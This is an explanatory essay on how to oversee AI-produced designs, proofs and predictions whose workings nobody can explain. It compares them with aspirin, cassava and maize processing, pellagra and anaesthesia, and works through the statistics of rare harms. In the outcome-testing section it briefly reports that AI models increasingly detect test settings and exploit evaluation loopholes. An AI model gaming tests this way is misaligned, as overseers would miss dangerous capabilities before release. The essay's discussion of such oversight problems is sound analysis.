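# Overseeing AI outputs that work for reasons no human can explain

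## What it means to rely on something without knowing why it works

AI systems now produce circuits, weather forecasts, mathematical proofs and training methods that pass their tests, although nobody can say why they work. A regulator, hospital or engineer who has to approve one must decide on what grounds to accept it and how widely to let it be used. Medicine has faced this problem since long before AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, before researchers worked out why it works.

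For seventy-two years, doctors gave people aspirin because it relieved pain and fever, without knowing how it did so. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, made the drug in 1897. Bayer put it on sale in 1899 and it quickly became popular, according to EBSCO's *History of aspirin*. The British pharmacologist John Vane did not discover how it works until 1971. *The mechanism of action of aspirin* (2003), a review by Vane and Botting, explains that aspirin blocks an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, which the body uses to make prostaglandins. Prostaglandins cause inflammation, swelling, pain and fever.

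A thing's mechanism is the chain of causes by which it produces its effect. An unexplained output is a design, prediction, proof or method from an AI that passes its tests although no human can say why it works. Aspirin was in much the same position before 1971, except that a chemist had made it.

### Opaque producers and opaque outputs

People who worry about "black boxes" often confuse the system that makes something with the thing it makes. The system here is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the results are good. Anyone with access can read every weight, but as *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) explains, the outputs reflect statistical correlations scattered across the network, so the weights may not reveal what caused a particular answer.

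Yet people can sometimes understand an AI's output even when they can't explain why the AI produced it. Google DeepMind (2023) built a system called FunSearch, in which a language model (a neural network trained on text) writes short programs, ordinary software scores them, and the best ones go back to the model to build on. Google DeepMind applied it to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid with three positions along each dimension without any three of them falling in a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Nobody can say why the language model wrote the winning program, but mathematicians can read the program and see how it builds the set. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the paper on the system, gives this as a reason to search for programs, since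 they tend to be easier to interpret than a bare list of points and experts can learn from them.

A search procedure short enough to fit on one page can produce a circuit that no engineer who examines it can explain. The procedure makes random changes to a circuit and keeps whichever version scores best.

When an AI system produces a circuit, a molecule or a proof, engineers can test that fixed object repeatedly without the system that made it. A prediction about one patient can't be examined separately from the network that made it, so testers have to judge the network on a large sample of its predictions. Their verdict no longer applies once someone retrains the network.

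### What a mechanism gives an overseer

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) argues that understanding lets a community anticipate, diagnose and correct failures. Aspirin illustrates this in practice.

Knowing a mechanism lets people make predictions outside the tested range, meaning the conditions, users and time spans under which the thing was tested. If aspirin works by blocking cyclooxygenase, then even before a trial, another drug that blocks the same enzyme should be expected to relieve pain and have similar side effects. Knowing the mechanism also helps people identify harms to look for. Some prostaglandins protect the stomach lining from acid, maintain kidney function and make blood platelets clump when the body needs them to, so a doctor who knows this will watch the stomach, the kidneys and any bleeding. Vane's finding explained both the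 benefits and the shared side effects of a whole family of drugs.

Knowing why a drug works also helps people fix its flaws. About twenty years after Vane's discovery, researchers found that the enzyme comes in two forms. COX-1 supports the body's normal functions, while COX-2 increases during inflammation and causes many of the symptoms of arthritis. Chemists could then look for a drug that blocked COX-2 and spared COX-1, which might give the same relief without harming the stomach. Without knowing the mechanism, they could only have tried one molecule after another.

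Still, a mechanism is an incomplete guide. Molecule of the Month's *Aspirin* (1996) notes that aspirin taken during a viral illness can be fatal to children with Reye's syndrome, a rare disease of the liver and brain. Aspirin's known effects on the stomach, kidneys and platelets give no reason to expect this danger in a child with influenza. A sound mechanism can even mislead people about the most important result, as it did with certain heart-rhythm drugs in the 1980s.

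### Judging by results

An overseer who doesn't know how something works must fall back on outcome testing, which means judging it by its measured results. Drug regulators already accept this and do not require a known mechanism before approving a drug. The method has two weaknesses. The result that matters is often slow or expensive to observe, so testers use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Something can also score well without achieving what the testers wanted to measure, which is called gaming the test or, in AI research, reward hacking.

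This second weakness is worse for AI than for medicine, because a drug cannot detect whether it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Because tests before release miss things, overseers add three safeguards. Staged rollout expands use in steps, with a decision at each one to continue or stop. Monitoring means watching systematically for harm or failure once the thing is in use. Withdrawal means taking it out of use, and includes the rule for when to do so. That rule is of little use unless somebody knows where the thing is running and has a replacement.

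New drugs are tested on fewer people than most patients would guess. The European Medicines Agency's *Note for Guidance on Population Exposure* (1995), the European text of a standard shared with the United States and Japan, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that do not threaten life. A company following it would usually treat 300 to 600 patients for six months and 100 patients for a year. In total, about 1,500 people would take the drug, including those who took it only briefly. Japan accepted a total as low as 500 because it required surveillance after the drug went on sale.

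Under the same guideline, what people know about how a drug works helps to decide how much outcome testing is enough. Larger or longer trials may be necessary if animal studies, related drugs or the drug's own pharmacology suggest a harm that develops late, or if the drug's benefit rests on a proxy measure.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

How much can a clean record prove? Suppose each use of a product carries the same small chance p of causing some particular harm, and one use does not affect the next. A single use passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and n uses in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one case in n uses is therefore

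1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose testers have watched n uses and seen no failures. To estimate how high the failure rate p could still be, statisticians conventionally find the value at which a run of n uses without failure would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening. That means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. This "rule of three" gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged their fellow surgeons to use it, as some were then claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. The paper gives the rule for n above 30.

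After 3,000 clean uses, the bound on the rate of harm is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses would appear at least once in those 3,000 with probability 1 − 0.9999^3,000, or about 26 per cent, so the test would miss it roughly three times in four. If a million people then used the product once each, about a hundred of them would be harmed.

| Uses with no harm seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of having seen a 1-in-1,000 harm | Chance of having seen a 1-in-10,000 harm |
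|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 78% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The hundred patients a drug company follows for a year match the top row, and the guideline gives the same figure of 3 per cent. Among 1,500 people, a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 would probably appear once or twice, which is too few cases to tell from coincidence. The guideline states that trials can't be expected to characterise rarer harms.

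The bound is a pessimistic limit and makes a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later decisions, in an effort to be conservative, can backfire. An estimate that starts from ignorance depends on how that ignorance is expressed. If every possible rate is treated as equally likely at the start, 3,000 clean uses leave an expected rate of about 1 in 3,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another textbook way of expressing ignorance, leaves about 1 in 6,000. The article advises using all the information available, and knowledge of a mechanism is such information. For example, someone who knows that a drug blocks the enzyme protecting the stomach should not estimate the risk of stomach bleeding as if they knew nothing about it.

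A count of zero harms also depends on how carefully people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. Counting cases works best for harms that stand out at once. If a drug adds one heart attack per 10,000 patients to the many that would have happened anyway, a count won't reveal it without an enormous comparison group.

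An overall figure can also hide large differences between kinds of patient, as Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) point out in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 60 of the 3,000 clean uses were by children, the bound for children is 3/60, or 1 in 20.

All of this assumes that future uses resemble past ones, with the same product and the same mix of people and conditions. Even when that holds, the calculation can require a great deal of evidence, as self-driving cars show. RAND, an American research institute, asked how many miles such cars would have to drive without failure to demonstrate a given level of safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives one of the answers as 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. (Three divided by 275 million gives the same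 rate.) Over that many miles the software, the roads and the traffic would all change. A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list, in a post headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts that the assumption is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful for checking boasts. If the evidence cannot support a safety claim even when nothing changes, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

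### Intellectual debt and the defence of the black box

In *Intellectual Debt*, Jonathan Zittrain (2022), a law and technology scholar at Harvard, uses the title phrase for what builds up when people accept answers and put off the explanations. He takes his model from drug discovery, where the leaflet for the wakefulness drug Provigil (modafinil) could state that "the mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown". Zittrain thinks such debt can be well worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown. But he objects that machine learning extends this kind of borrowing to almost every field at once.

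One of his fears is that unusual inputs will produce surprises. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no change, and Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole. The classifier had been accurate on ordinary pictures, but ordinary testing could not have established more than that. An attacker can deliberately break the assumption that future uses will resemble past ones by choosing unusual inputs.

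Zittrain worries more about how unexplained answers interact. Each may work well alone but cause problems when combined with others, and the number of combinations to test grows fast. Ten drugs make 45 pairs, and 1,013 combinations of two or more. His best example is a used biology book about flies, which two sellers on Amazon were offering in 2011 for about $1.7 million and $2.1 million. One seller set its price each day at 99.83 per cent of the other's, and the other set its own at 127.059 per cent of the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent.

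The story is mixed evidence about the risks of opacity. Both pricing rules were simple, and anyone who saw them side by side could have predicted the result with a pocket calculator. So explained parts can combine badly too, and testing each part alone would not have caught the problem. But when a part is unexplained, people have no rule to calculate from, so they learn about the interaction when it happens. Zittrain proposes a "balance sheet" of where society has come to rely on unexplained answers, with data sets and algorithms held where academics can scrutinise them.

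Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, defended the black box in 2019. When she asked colleagues in the physical sciences and engineering why they avoided methods such as deep learning, most said they could not interpret the results. Holm thought this too hasty. She would use a black box where a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one. An example from her own field is software that outlines the objects in microscope images, where saving weeks of a graduate student's time matters more than a few disputed pixels. She would also use one where it gives the best results available, even at high stakes, as when AI helps radiologists to detect cancers. A black box can also prompt research. After a network learned to tell male from female retinas, which nobody had noticed were different, scientists set out to find the difference.

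Holm adds that people routinely accept human judgement without fully understanding where it comes from. That is true, but the comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because others can question a human expert and hold that person to account. Heidari and Mohseni make this observation in answer to a similar point about trust in experts.

Holm and Zittrain disagree less than their titles suggest. Holm concedes that AI systems can be biased, easily fooled and unreliable outside the domain of their training, and that no black box will explain why a bridge collapses. The main difference is that Holm considers one black box at a time, for a user who can work out how much harm an error would do, while Zittrain considers all of them together. Holm's approach seems right for the microscope images, where errors do little harm, are easy to see and stay within one laboratory. It gets harder to apply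 as the possible errors become rarer and more serious, because the user then cannot know how much harm they would do, and 3,000 good results are little help in estimating it. Whether accuracy alone can justify an unexplained model in medicine is still disputed.

### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni offer a way to keep the accounts Zittrain asked for. They call a finding verified when someone has checked that it is correct by methods the scientific community accepts: the researchers' own validation, independent replication, or a formal proof checked by computer. They call it understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. They say general anaesthesia was verified but not understood for more than a century, and the psychiatric drug lithium still is.

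They would let people act on verified findings, under four rules. Researchers who report an AI-found result should state whether any human can explain why it holds. Anyone who relies on an unexplained result in an argument should say that it is unexplained, so that later readers don't assume it is understood. Funders should pay for explaining such results as research in its own right. That work should start with findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on what people want science to do for them.

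The word "verified" is used for very different levels of assurance. A computer-checked proof about all whole numbers covers every case, so the remaining doubts are whether the formal statement means what people think it means and whether the checker is sound. A drug that 1,500 people took without serious harm also counts as verified, but that result shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of serious harm is below about 1 in 500. A label would be much more informative if it gave the tested range along with the word "verified".

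### Explaining AI outputs in 2026

Since about 2016, researchers in explainable AI have tried to explain the outputs of black-box models. They mostly do this after the fact, by using a second, simpler model to imitate the black box or by scoring how much each input contributed to the answer. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that this effort has failed by its own standards. If the second model matched the original completely, they reason, the original would no longer be a black box. If it doesn't match, the explanation is unfaithful or nobody knows how faithful it is. They would instead have qualified experts check outputs against established knowledge and real-world results.

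A rough explanation of an output can be useful when someone has measured where it goes wrong. But *Brokerage in the Black Box* cites studies in which different explanation methods credited the same output to different inputs, and a user has no easy way to choose between conflicting explanations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify how a network's components actually combine to carry out a computation, though even a faithful explanation at that level may be too complex for most people to use.

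*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that people exaggerate how far technical opacity prevents useful disclosure. The paper focuses on restraining self-serving decision-makers, and for that purpose it can be enough to disclose what a system's designers told it to optimise or what data they trained it on. Such disclosures do not explain how the system works or list the harms it could cause, but they can show the range in which it has been tested. A hospital that learns a model was trained only on data from adults has enough reason not to use it on children, even without knowing how the model works.

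## Cassava and maize: food processing that worked before anyone could explain it

Cooks were making cassava and maize safe to eat long before anyone could explain how their methods worked. Cassava is a starchy root that can release cyanide, and maize can leave people who live on it short of a vitamin. Chemists have since worked out most of what the traditional methods do to both foods. We also know what happened when people changed a step or took the crop somewhere new.

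### Cassava and cyanide

Farmers across the tropics grow cassava because it survives drought and poor soil, and its roots can stay in the ground until other food runs out. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, describe how the root becomes poisonous. Its cells store a compound called linamarin, and their walls hold an enzyme that breaks linamarin down. When an animal bites the root, the two mix. The enzyme turns linamarin into acetone cyanohydrin, which then breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide. This last step happens on its own if the mixture is warm or not too acidic.

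Traditional processing sets off the same reaction before the meal, so most of the cyanide escapes. Peeling comes first and removes the most poisonous part. In bitter varieties, the peel contains about 650 parts per million of cyanide and the flesh 310, according to *Naturally Occurring Plant Food Toxicants and the Role of Food Processing Methods*. Grating breaks the cells open and lets the enzyme reach the linamarin. Soaking or fermenting gives the enzyme and microbes days to work. Pressing squeezes out water containing dissolved cyanohydrin, and drying or roasting drives off more of the poison.

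The order of the steps matters, and the right order is not intuitive. Boiling or baking pieces of fresh root usually leaves half or more of the cyanide in place, as *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports, probably because heat disables the enzyme before it has finished working. Fermentation makes the mash acidic, and in gari, a popular granular cassava food, the acid stabilizes the cyanohydrin so well that even boiling heat removes it only slowly. Pressing removes poison that later heating would largely leave behind, though it may look like only a way to save drying time.

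A cook trying to discover all this by leaving out one step at a time would have noticed the worst mistakes, since a large dose of cyanide causes vomiting, dizziness and headache within about four to six hours. Smaller doses don't cause these early symptoms. Konzo, the disease that Nzwalo and Cliff review, permanently cripples the legs. It begins suddenly, but only after several weeks on a diet of badly processed cassava with too little protein. It sometimes follows a long walk, which makes the walk look like the cause. Taste did not protect people either. Processing improves the flavour, but families in the outbreaks still ate under-processed cassava as almost their only food. Hunger may have left them little choice.

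A single household is also too small an experiment. *Pattern and Epidemiology of Poisoning in the East African Region* gives the incidence in one Mozambican village during the 1981 epidemic as 34 cases per 1,000 people. If cases occurred at random, the probability that a family of six had none would be (1 − 0.034)^6, or about 81 per cent. Cases cluster in families, so even more households would have had no cases.

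People therefore looked elsewhere for the cause. In the Congo, "konzo" was the name of a charm that hunters used to weaken the legs of wild animals, and villagers believed the disease was punishment for misusing the charm. Doctors at first suspected a virus in Mozambique and attributed some cases in the Democratic Republic of Congo to polio.

### Where the cassava method failed

Published reports up to 2009 add up to 6,788 cases of konzo, but Nzwalo and Cliff cite an unofficial estimate of 100,000 in the Democratic Republic of Congo alone in 2000. The gap is believable because nobody was watching for the disease where it occurs. In northern Mozambique in 1981, health workers had to search for patients for two months, on motorcycles and on foot, to learn that an epidemic had caused more than 1,000 cases.

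Many outbreaks began after people shortened the processing. In Kahemba, a district in the south-west of the Democratic Republic of Congo, women are supposed to soak the roots for three or four nights. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that shortcuts become common during drought or when traders are buying heavily, and that konzo has reached up to 20 per cent of people in certain villages. Children can be harmed without becoming lame. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports that healthy schoolchildren in konzo areas show cognitive impairment compared with children from elsewhere. *World Health Organization estimates of the global and regional disease burden* found the data too poor to estimate how many people cassava poisons outright.

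Following the traditional method exactly could also fail, because plants short of water make more linamarin, sometimes more than the method can remove. *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots* reports that fresh bitter roots contain 100 to 500 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram and that traditional fermentation removes over 90 per cent of it. The international limit for cassava flour is 10 milligrams per kilogram. A 90 per cent reduction would bring the mildest of these roots down to that limit and leave the strongest at five times it, even before drying concentrates what remains.

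The method's safety also depended on what else people ate. The body uses sulphur from protein to dispose of cyanide, and cassava roots contain little protein. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes outbreaks in three countries in which people of the same ethnic group, living only five kilometres away, had almost no konzo. They lived near the sea, a lake, a forest or a town, and ate more fish or meat. A village that copied its neighbours' cassava recipe exactly but had no fish would have lacked part of what kept those neighbours safe.

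Scientists still do not know which cassava compound damages the nerves, or how, but they have found a way to prevent the disease. They used their knowledge of how linamarin breaks down to devise a "wetting method", in which cooks moisten the flour and let it stand so that the enzyme can break down the remaining linamarin. Villagers in Mozambique and Tanzania tried the method and accepted it.

### Maize without lime

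Cooks in Mexico and Central America have long boiled maize with lime, a powder made from burnt limestone, or with wood ash. *Mycotoxins during the Processes of Nixtamalization and Tortilla Production* describes how the cook then leaves the kernels to steep overnight, washes off the lime and some of the loosened hulls, and grinds the kernels into dough for tortillas.

Cooks could see that the kernels softened and shed their hulls, but not that the process also protected people from pellagra, a disease that inflames the skin and causes diarrhoea, dementia and sometimes death. People get pellagra when they lack both niacin (vitamin B3) and tryptophan, which the body can turn into niacin. Most of the niacin in cereals is chemically bound, and people can use only about 25 to 30 per cent of the bound forms, according to *Biological Properties of Vitamins of the B-Complex, Part 1*. Alkali such as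 lime breaks some of those bonds, releasing between 8 and 65 per cent of the niacin in measurements cited in *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe*.

Researchers still disagree about why treating maize with lime prevents pellagra. *Extrusion and nixtamalization conditions influence the magnitude of change in the nutrients* reports that some think it works mainly by improving the balance of amino acids in the maize. Cooks may have kept using lime because it improved the dough, and gained the protection without looking for it. If so, people who ground or cooked their maize another way would have seen no reason to use lime.

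Maize spread abroad without the lime treatment, and pellagra appeared in Spain, Italy, France and Romania, and later in Africa. Frank (2022), in *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease*, attributes the loss of the treatment in Africa to the sailors and traders who brought the crop there, few of whom cooked or farmed. As a doctor in Tanzania in the late 1970s, Frank cured pellagra patients within days with an injection of B vitamins costing a few pennies. The same people typically returned a year later, when their villages were again living on stored maize.

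In the American South, a second change used up a safety margin that nobody knew about. Poor Southerners had eaten cornmeal, salt pork and molasses for generations, and pellagra had been rare. Around 1901 an inventor named Beall patented a mill that removed the germ, the oily part of the kernel that turns rancid. The new meal kept longer and could travel by rail from the Midwest, but it had lost much of its niacin. *The Rise and Fall of Pellagra in the American South* (Clay, Schmick and Troesken, 2017) cites a survey of six South Carolina mill towns where almost 60 per cent of residents ate shipped cornmeal daily and only 12 per cent ate local meal daily.

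The timing fits, but that alone is weak evidence. Clay and colleagues found a better test by studying the spread of the boll weevil, a beetle that destroyed cotton crops across the South. If cotton had been crowding out food crops, pellagra should have fallen where the weevil arrived. It did, and it fell most in the counties that had grown the most cotton. Farmers there had turned to food crops, some of them rich in niacin. This is good evidence that the local food supply mattered, but it does not show how much of the pellagra the new mill caused.

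Pellagra peaked in the South in 1928, with about 230,000 cases and more than 7,000 deaths. Distillations, a history of science magazine, puts the national total between 1900 and 1940 at three million cases and a hundred thousand deaths.

### Goldberger and the germ theory

Most American doctors at first thought pellagra was an infection, and they had some evidence. *Prevalence of Pellagra* (1914), a report on a South Carolina county, noted that new cases appeared close to old ones and that the disease spread fastest where sewage disposal was poor. But poor families lived close together, with bad sanitation, and ate the same bad food, so diet could also explain the pattern.

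In 1914 the US government put Joseph Goldberger, a Public Health Service doctor, in charge of the pellagra problem. He noticed that inmates of asylums and orphanages fell ill while the staff never did, which an infection could hardly explain. He sent better food to two orphanages and part of an asylum where pellagra was common. The next spring, when new cases usually appeared, there were none. When his money ran out, the old diet returned, and 40 per cent of the children at one of the orphanages developed pellagra.

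Goldberger next tried to cause the disease in healthy men. At a Mississippi prison farm in 1915, eleven convicts volunteered in exchange for pardons. From April they ate biscuits, grits, cornbread, rice, syrup and some vegetables, without the meat, milk, eggs and beans the other prisoners received. *Public Health Service Discovers Cause and Cure of Pellagra* (1915) reports that the characteristic rash began to appear in September. Six of the eleven developed it, and outside specialists confirmed the diagnosis. None of the twenty other convicts whom the doctors watched for comparison fell ill.

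If the diet had made no difference, the chance that all six cases would fall among the eleven men on it would have been about 1 in 1,600. The volunteers were not chosen at random, so the comparison was imperfect, but the opposite change in diet at the orphanages had already supported the same conclusion.

Many doctors still would not accept it. One in Birmingham, Alabama, called the prison experiment "half-baked", according to the Office of NIH History's *Goldberger and the "Pellagra Germ"*. In 1916 Goldberger, his wife and several colleagues exposed themselves to patients' blood, mucus and skin scabs at what he called "filth parties". None of them caught pellagra, but a few doctors were still opposed. Other doctors had been treating patients with Salvarsan, a syphilis drug.

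Goldberger's remedy had strong results, but he did not know which nutrient was missing. His opponents' explanation was wrong. The biochemist Conrad Elvehjem identified the nutrient as niacin in 1937, twenty-two years after the prison experiment. Frank estimates that hundreds of thousands of preventable cases occurred in those two decades.

The germ theory was not the only cause of the delay. *Scintillations from the Pellagra Symposium* (1915) records a medical meeting that year at which one of Goldberger's colleagues read out the diet that had produced pellagra and pointed out that it was almost exactly what every poor Southerner ate. Accepting the result meant admitting that the cotton economy was making its workers ill, which many local leaders refused to do. People who did accept it often could not afford milk and meat. After a flood in Mississippi, relief workers taught families about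 diet and the state distributed yeast, a source of the missing nutrient, but *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* reports that pellagra increased over the next two years.

Once people knew that a lack of niacin caused pellagra, a much cheaper remedy became possible, because producers could add the vitamin to foods that poor people already bought. Between 1942 and 1949, 28 states passed laws requiring it in some staple foods, and by the 1950s the disease had largely disappeared from the United States. Clay and colleagues attribute part of the decline to better medical understanding and part to these laws.

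### Can a practice contain more knowledge than its users?

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people can develop a technique that works before they can explain why it does. As Marginal Revolution's *Improving But Not Learning by Doing* (2018) summarises the book, many complex techniques grew out of small, poorly understood improvements that people passed down over generations. Someone who inherits such a technique may do better by copying it than by reasoning about it.

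Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested part of this idea in Lille, France, in an experiment they published in 2019. Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which gave 20,736 arrangements. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the centre and how far they put the wheel off balance in the right direction. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in the chain.

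Average speed on the final try rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth. The best possible speed was about 154. Each student then took a test of understanding, which involved looking at ten pairs of wheels and predicting which wheel in each pair would be faster. The average score did not improve, at 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the last.

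In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. These theories did not help them build faster wheels. Most of the useful theories covered only one of the two factors, and students who inherited one learned more about that factor and less about the other. They had mostly tried arrangements based on the theory, so they had little chance to discover what it left out.

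François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon doubted the test of understanding. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they explain that students could answer "no difference" for any pair, and that answer was always wrong. A student who assumed that each answer would be right about a third of the time would have lost marks unfairly. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option and added a group who had never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

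A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the task with 90 people in Gothenburg and reported the results in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They also removed the "no difference" option, but scores on the ten pairs still did not track speed. However, the participants' written theories improved over the first four people in each chain, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because people practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. Their own measure is also weak in one respect, because everyone after the first person had read a predecessor's theory, so some of the improvement may have been copying.

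The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd deny ever claiming that reasoning plays no role. They claim that a technology can improve without a matching gain in individual understanding. That still looks right, though the later experiments make it doubtful that the students learned nothing. The students did not search blindly, either. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher who took no part in the work, says that "learners do not tinker at random".

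The wheel gives results much faster than cassava does, which limits it as a model. Each student learned the wheel's speed within a minute or so, and could keep a good arrangement and drop a bad one. A cook who skipped a night's soaking might not see the harm for weeks, and might then blame a magic charm. The experiments support Henrich where results are quick and easy to see. Where harm is slow to appear, a safe method has to spread some other way, perhaps because its users stay healthier or because it also makes better dough. No wheel experiment has tested this.

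Survivorship bias is a further problem. Cassava processing and lime-cooked maize are famous because chemists later found good reasons for them. Useless and harmful customs also last, and a fair test of Henrich's argument would have to count them too. For example, Italian authorities issued proclamations against spoiled maize in the eighteenth century because they believed it caused pellagra. Similar laws were still in force when *Theories as to Pellagra* (1916) appeared, so the rule had lasted 150 years despite being aimed at the wrong cause. A practice's age alone is therefore weak evidence that it works. The evidence is stronger when many people have depended heavily on the practice and stayed well, as whole populations did on lime-cooked maize.

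Such a record covers only the tested range, which for a traditional food includes the local soil, the weather and whatever else people eat. Copying every step is sensible for someone who can't tell which ones matter, though it preserves useless steps along with vital ones. Copying also fails when the result depended partly on the surroundings, as it did for cassava eaters near the sea, who were partly protected by the fish they ate. A circuit that a computer had evolved on one chip had the same problem when its designer moved it to another.

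Each harmful change had a benefit that people noticed at once. Shorter soaking got cassava to market sooner, and removing the germ kept cornmeal fresh. A test of such a change would have to last at least as long as the harm takes to appear. The Mississippi prisoners' rash took five months to show, so a three-month trial of their diet would have shown some upset stomachs and nervous complaints but no recognisable pellagra.

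## General anaesthesia: daily use without an agreed mechanism

General anaesthesia is a reversible loss of consciousness that doctors produce with drugs so that surgeons can operate. More than 300 million people a year undergo it, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, although scientists still disagree about how the drugs work. An anaesthetist can see within minutes whether a patient is unconscious and still breathing, whereas a mistake with cassava can take weeks to show. The profession has built most of its safety methods on this quick feedback.

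### Ether after 1846

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether vapour to a patient, Gilbert Abbott, in front of doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. A surgeon cut out a tumour, and Abbott said afterwards that he had felt no pain, as Harvard Medicine Magazine's *What Happens to the Brain Under Anesthesia* recounts. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, had already used ether in surgery in 1842, but Darwish, Kumar and colleagues (2024) note in *Inhaled Anesthetics* that he did not publish until 1849.

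Morton had patented the liquid under the name "Letheon" and kept its identity secret. After two operations the hospital's surgeons refused to use it again until he told them what it was, which he did on 7 November, according to *Crawford Williamson Long and Ether*. They then knew which substance they had been giving, but nobody could have told them how it worked.

The first paper on the operations appeared on 18 November, and surgeons in London and Paris were using ether by December. Some American cities were slower. *Ether Anesthesia, Its History and Semi-Centennial Anniversary* found no operation under ether in New York before February 1847, or in Philadelphia before July. It also quotes the London surgeon Robert Liston, who tried ether on two patients and was delighted that it worked "without apparently any bad result". Two patients were enough to show that ether prevented pain, but far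 too few to estimate how often it might kill.

Still, the alternative was surgery on a conscious patient, so even a fairly dangerous drug could be worth using. Surgeons adopted ether with some caution. *Honour and subsistence* cites historical research showing that American surgeons did not operate much more often once they had it, except on the most gravely ill.

British doctors soon switched to chloroform, which the Edinburgh obstetrician James Young Simpson had tried with friends at a dinner party in 1847. The switch was probably a mistake. Harfaoui, Alilou and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Safety in Anesthesiology*, give early death rates of 1 in 2,000 to 2,500 for chloroform and 1 in 25,000 for ether. An individual doctor would have struggled to notice this tenfold difference because both risks were so small. A doctor who gave chloroform to 500 patients had roughly an 80 per cent chance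 of seeing no deaths from it.

### From fat to proteins

In 1847, Ernst von Bibra and Emil Harless proposed the first theory of how ether works, which was that it dissolves fat in the brain. They had given ether to animals and found that the animals' brains afterwards contained less fat and their livers more. *The short (and messy) life of the protagon theory of anaesthesia* (Perkins-McVey, 2026) argues that Bibra and Harless looked at fat because chemists had already spent decades extracting and naming the fatty substances of the brain.

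Hans Meyer in 1899 and Charles Overton in 1901 strengthened the fat theory by finding that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in fat, the more potent it is. Nerve cells have fatty outer membranes, so Meyer and Overton proposed that the drug dissolves in the membrane and, above a certain concentration, stops the cell from working properly.

Darwish and colleagues list several objections. The relationship is only approximate, and some substances that dissolve well in fat do not anaesthetise anyone. Several anaesthetics also come in two mirror-image forms. These should dissolve equally well in fat, yet one form acts more strongly than the other on certain proteins in nerve cells. (The difference is smaller in living animals than in laboratory dishes.)

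In 1984 Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb showed that the relationship did not require fat. They used a fat-free preparation of luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. *Touch, light, wounding* explains that anaesthetics acted on this protein in proportion to their fat solubility, just as they do on animals. Franks and Lieb suggested that the drugs fit into greasy pockets in proteins. The link between potency and fat solubility, which was the best evidence for the fat theory, therefore supported a protein theory equally well.

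Researchers then looked for the brain protein that anaesthetics act on. The leading candidate was the GABA-A receptor, which makes a nerve cell less likely to fire when the chemical messenger GABA binds to it. Many anaesthetics strengthen this effect. In an experiment on mice, a mutation at a single position in the receptor markedly weakened some of the animals' responses to propofol and etomidate, two injected anaesthetics. This was much better evidence than any correlation could provide, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it decisive in *Genetic and Molecular Regulation of Neuronal Excitability in Anesthesia and Pain*.

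### Many targets at once

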